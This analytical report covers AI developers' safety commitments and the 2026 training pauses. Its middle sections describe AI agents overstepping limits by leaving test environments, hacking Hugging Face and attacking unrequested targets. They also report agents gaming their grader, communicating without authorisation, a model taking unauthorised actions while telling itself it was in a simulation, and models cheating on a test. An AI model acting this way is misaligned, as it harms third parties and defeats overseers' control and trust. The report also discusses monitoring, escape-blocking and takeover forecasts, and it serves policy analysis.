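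European law influenced the French company Mistral more than Anthropic's example or Mistral's own voluntary promise did. Mistral published its first model in September 2023 with a note that it had no moderation mechanism, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that regulators should concentrate on finished products instead of the models underneath. At the Seoul summit, Mistral promised a safety framework, but it missed the deadline. In July 2025 it signed the EU's code, which requires such a framework.

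In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety, protect data, be more open about what their systems can do, and study the risks of advanced AI. These commitments were much like the Seoul ones, but did not include setting thresholds at which companies would stop.

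Chinese law gave Chinese developers a more immediate reason to act. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment that gives heavy weight to political content. A developer can pass it without doing much about biological weapons. Safety results also vary by company. On the HELM AIR safety benchmark, Alibaba's Qwen3 beat both Gemini and Llama, while DeepSeek's R1 ranked near the bottom. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found safety very uneven across American and Chinese models.

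Amodei's second route has little effect on these companies. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese customers can't switch to it, and few of DeepSeek's engineers are choosing between the two employers. Amodei appealed to those engineers directly in an interview with ChinaTalk, where he discussed how readily DeepSeek's model produces information about biological weapons. In the same interview he argued for tighter controls on the chips they need. He may be right about both, but engineers are unlikely to take moral advice from a competitor who is trying to restrict their access to chips.

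DeepSeek became more open about safety in 2025, but for a reason unrelated to Anthropic. When it submitted its paper on R1 to the journal *Nature*, the reviewers asked for more detail, and the published version includes more information about the model's safety.

### Does leading make the race faster?

In Amodei's theory, a lead gives a company more influence over its rivals, but he accepts that it also speeds up the whole field. An early reader of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the company's March 2023 statement of strategy, found its outlook cogent but thought the most important disagreement was over how likely it was to accelerate the race, and how bad that would be.

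Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races and drawing others into both, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practice. He calls Anthropic's idea of the best safety practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the second race doesn't make up for the first. Some of the gaps in Anthropic's practice are quite basic. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones. If every developer matched that standard, none would test whether its models could help with chemical weapons.

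The two men disagree mainly about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei believes it can make the risks very small. If so, each practice a rival copies makes up for a good deal of extra speed in AI development. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's models, but he doesn't expect the same methods to be enough for a superintelligent one. If they aren't, copying them leaves most of the danger in place, and the extra competition brings it sooner.

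Anthropic might avoid part of the trade-off by staying slightly behind. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still partly works for a company that isn't in the lead, and Mowshowitz thinks this undermines the case for leading. A company in second place could still publish its methods, recruit on its reputation and report on its risks. It would lose some influence, but nobody has measured how much. Dubach adds that a company's influence may shrink as it succeeds, because rivals have less reason to copy a company that is taking their revenue and contracts.

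Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's rivals also sometimes "do something great and we follow them". OpenAI's newest models cheat less than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's test, so the next versions of Claude will show whether Anthropic can follow OpenAI's example.

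## Why did leading developers start to slow down in 2026?

When developers slowed down for safety before 2026, they usually held back a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic with the first Claude. In August and September 2026, both companies disclosed that they had paused some of their training. Nolan observed that they now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a rival's better model.

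The table separates what people said in these months from what their companies did.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems | None yet |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" | None directly |
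| 18 August | OpenAI says it is slowing model development | Two-week pause in some training, with its largest run on hold |
| About 1 September | Anthropic discloses its own pause | Several weeks without training some unreleased models |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk back it | Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promises of controls and audits |
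| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law and announces a delay | Anthropic starts training its next model at least six weeks late |
| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines under the accord | First steps due by 31 December |

### The July incident and the two pauses

OpenAI said on 21 July that an agent running on its advanced models had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). Amodei describes a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and they tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

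OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, discusses reward hacking, unauthorised communication and hard tasks that gave the agents no safe way out. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Redwood Research thought the agents were seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. Every frontier developer trains its models to earn high scores, so the problem could easily arise elsewhere.

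In late July Anthropic reported two incidents involving its models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. The model initially assumed it was in a simulation, and continued to do so after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic called this "motivated reasoning". The models in both incidents were running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of the tests.

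Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also added monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and that automatically stops the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

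Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. It cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks models' attempts to escape tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while researchers who normally trained new models worked on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is a better design than a fixed number of weeks because the pause lasts until the work is done. But Anthropic set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

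The pauses left most of both companies' business running. Axios pointed out that neither was stopping.

### Amodei's two proposals

Amodei's September essay was the first detailed plan for a slowdown from the head of a frontier developer. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm it. He does not mean that they stop training. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

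1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this needs government support, because competitors that coordinate may break the law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

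Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for other developers. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They address a weakness of every earlier promise to slow down, since an outside tester who sees only a finished model can't tell whether its developer paused or is training another model on different chips. Embedded evaluators could still miss things if they depend on the company for information, and Anthropic can withdraw their access as long as no law requires the company to provide it.

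By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wanted a law. His second essay would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. It suggests five elements for the law:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
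- Government agencies, or testers that they license, examine frontier models.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A developer waits before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it.
- The law paces the frontier itself. Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

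The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Developers have used models for smaller jobs for years, such as writing code that filters training data, so he wanted to draw the line somewhere between those jobs and full recursive self-improvement.

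Anthropic took a few of these steps itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. A reader replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which might matter more than the delay.

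### The White House accord

President Trump had a lighter arrangement in mind. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI, together with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

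1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training as well as use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

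The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Duball found no means of enforcing it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. Some signers were already doing some of what the accord commits them to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

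The four layers don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The Seoul commitments, which all six companies had accepted, went further because they ruled out developing some models. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who checks whether controls work may visit once a year and see only what the company prepares.

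The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But no deadline says when the auditors must finish their work, so a company could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later.

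### What each company has done

| Company | Done | Promised or endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paused some training for several weeks; moved staff to security; brought in embedded evaluators; delayed its next model by at least six weeks | The 14-day wait, the accord, and a law that would bind its rivals too |
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest run on hold in August; added monitoring; stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September | Amodei's September proposal and the accord |
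| Google DeepMind | No training pause disclosed by early September | Amodei's September proposal, through Hassabis, and the accord, through Google |
| xAI | No training pause disclosed by early September | Amodei's September proposal and the accord, both through Musk |

Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed that AI should slow down but had not shown that they had slowed anything themselves. The accord may change more at xAI than at Google, which already had safety teams and published safety reports. Because xAI is part of SpaceX, SpaceX's board has to set up the committee.

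Even OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman said on television on 29 September that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The same day, at its annual developer event, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent and persistent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company can slow the training of new models while hurrying to sell its existing ones, but faster sales also bring in money and users for the next round of models.

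### Which causes fit the evidence?

The July hack can't have started Anthropic's concern, because the company had begun moving the 150 engineers to security work in April and had called for a global way to pause in June. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, had rejected employees' warnings about weak monitoring that year, and the company announced a slowdown four weeks after disclosing the hack. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) links the slowdown directly to the hack. OpenAI also cited its tests of Astra, the model for which it could no longer rule out critical hacking ability. Those tests might have forced some delay on their own, but the hack best explains why the company paused training on other models.

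Amodei named two things that had convinced him in recent months. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. The two are more alarming together because the incident suggested that agents could already work as a determined group against their developer's wishes, and the faster progress suggested that such a group might soon be able to do far more harm. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone who sees unreleased models, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

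Years of argument seem to have had the most influence on how people understood the incident. A breach that hurt nobody and cost little would not normally lead a company to stop work on its main products. Amodei had helped write about reward hacking in 2016, and ten years later he recognised it in agents that attacked their own grader. He could treat a small loss as a warning about the next model because he already had a theory that the same fault becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Yann LeCun, who rejects that theory, blamed similar incidents on leaky sandboxes. OpenAI's pause fits either interpretation, because the company used the time to repair its research environments but also traced the agents' behaviour to its training methods.

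Pressure from staff probably helped, though its effect is easy to exaggerate. Roon, a commentator on X widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, responded to the two pauses with "Pacing the frontier success story?" and asked the companies to act next time before they lost control of anything. But the employees' letter had asked the US government for help and had not asked their employers to pause. The letter is a better explanation for Amodei's September essay than for the pauses, because Anthropic had cited it when promising to say more about pacing.

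Fear of new federal rules explains little of the slowdown. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said events had made its earlier proposals obsolete. Amodei wanted regulation but worried that it would come too late. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Lawsuits were a more immediate threat. The plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. Anthropic told potential investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

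OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which could have made them either more or less willing to slow down. A pause delays products, but another hack just before a share sale could cost much more. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion. The Next Web noted with some scorn that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had called for an industry slowdown, released a model it had earlier withheld and filed for its share sale.

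Anthropic's shares were already trading by the time of the November delay. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they rose about 8% that morning, after dipping below their $83 offering price the week before. One morning's trading is little evidence of what caused the rise, but investors clearly did not react badly to the announcement. If caution raises a company's value, it is harder to tell whether the company is acting out of conviction or because caution is good business.

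The November delay is still the best evidence of conviction. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, and that the company had decided to require a higher standard before training the next generation. Rivals had not matched the change, and no law required it. But a large training run can start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when this one would otherwise have begun. The company also needed better security for its weights anyway, since a thief could sell or misuse them.

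### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be almost half its lead. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project instead measured the delay by using a model of AI progress to estimate how much later dangerous abilities would arrive.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median results for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can do all their work. The second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

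| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model can help with AI research | Developers keep it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| 60–90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months to the first and 3.5–5 months to the second |

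The first result means that Anthropic would make up 93–95% of the six weeks (42 days) lost, because its researchers would keep working while the large training run is delayed. They would test new methods on smaller models, use existing AI systems to write code, and apply what they learn to the model that starts training in January. That model would start late but should be better than the one they would have started in November.

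The 14-day wait slows the research itself, and it does so again with every new model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model doubles the speed of research. During the wait, researchers have only the old model, and in 14 days they complete work that would take seven days with the new one, so they lose seven days. If the first milestone comes after two new models and the second after four in total, the first arrives 14 days late and the second 28 days late. The AI Futures Project's model is much more complicated, but small losses accumulate in it too, because each system helps to build the next.

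These figures are uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low, and says the results for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The results for the 14-day wait also depend on the wait lasting, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. A competitor that doesn't wait could reach the milestone first. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so it has a reason to look hard for weaknesses in modest measures.

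The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose. A company that spends six weeks improving security before it trains a model can protect that model better, even if the model arrives almost on schedule. But the estimate also casts doubt on how much Anthropic is sacrificing. If it makes up nearly all the lost progress, it gives up some weeks of selling a better product and very little of its long-term position.

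### Too much government, too little, or no full stop

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had been happy with the voluntary accord, and credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. His suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and would find it easier to obey a law requiring them than a rival starting from nothing would. A company in a small group of licensed developers may also come to favour licensing because it limits competition.

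Other parts of the plan seem to go against Anthropic's interests. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that obeys the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company writing rules for its own benefit would normally ask for protection from both stricter state laws and liability. The waiting period would also bind the developers with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

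Critics of the accord thought it asked far too little. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race could reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents as a sign of what more capable models might do.

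Trump defended self-policing by arguing that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to understand. Complexity does make a brief inspection less useful, but it is also a good reason to have evaluators stay long enough to understand what they see. Mowshowitz also supports liability, but doesn't think it is enough by itself. A company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, so the fear of lawsuits gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more.

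Lifland welcomed most of Amodei's proposals, including the power to block dangerous training, though he expects disputes over which models are too risky. He would prefer limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He also wants companies to pause all research on more capable AI as soon as possible, which he thinks would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He thinks the two governments should then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

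Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks the benefits are too great to give up, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Finally, he believes that developers can make AI safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

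The first two reasons apply mainly to a pause that is long or that only one side observes. Lifland's plan allows for China refusing, and a delay of a few years would only postpone the benefits, although some people would die waiting. So the third reason matters most. Amodei thought in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, and that nobody should count on AI to speed up the safety research.

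Amodei says that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even his shorter estimate, a slowdown of one or two years, would probably use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He hopes that controls on chip exports will hold China back, and he wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. A few days later Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to cooperate much further because America was ahead.
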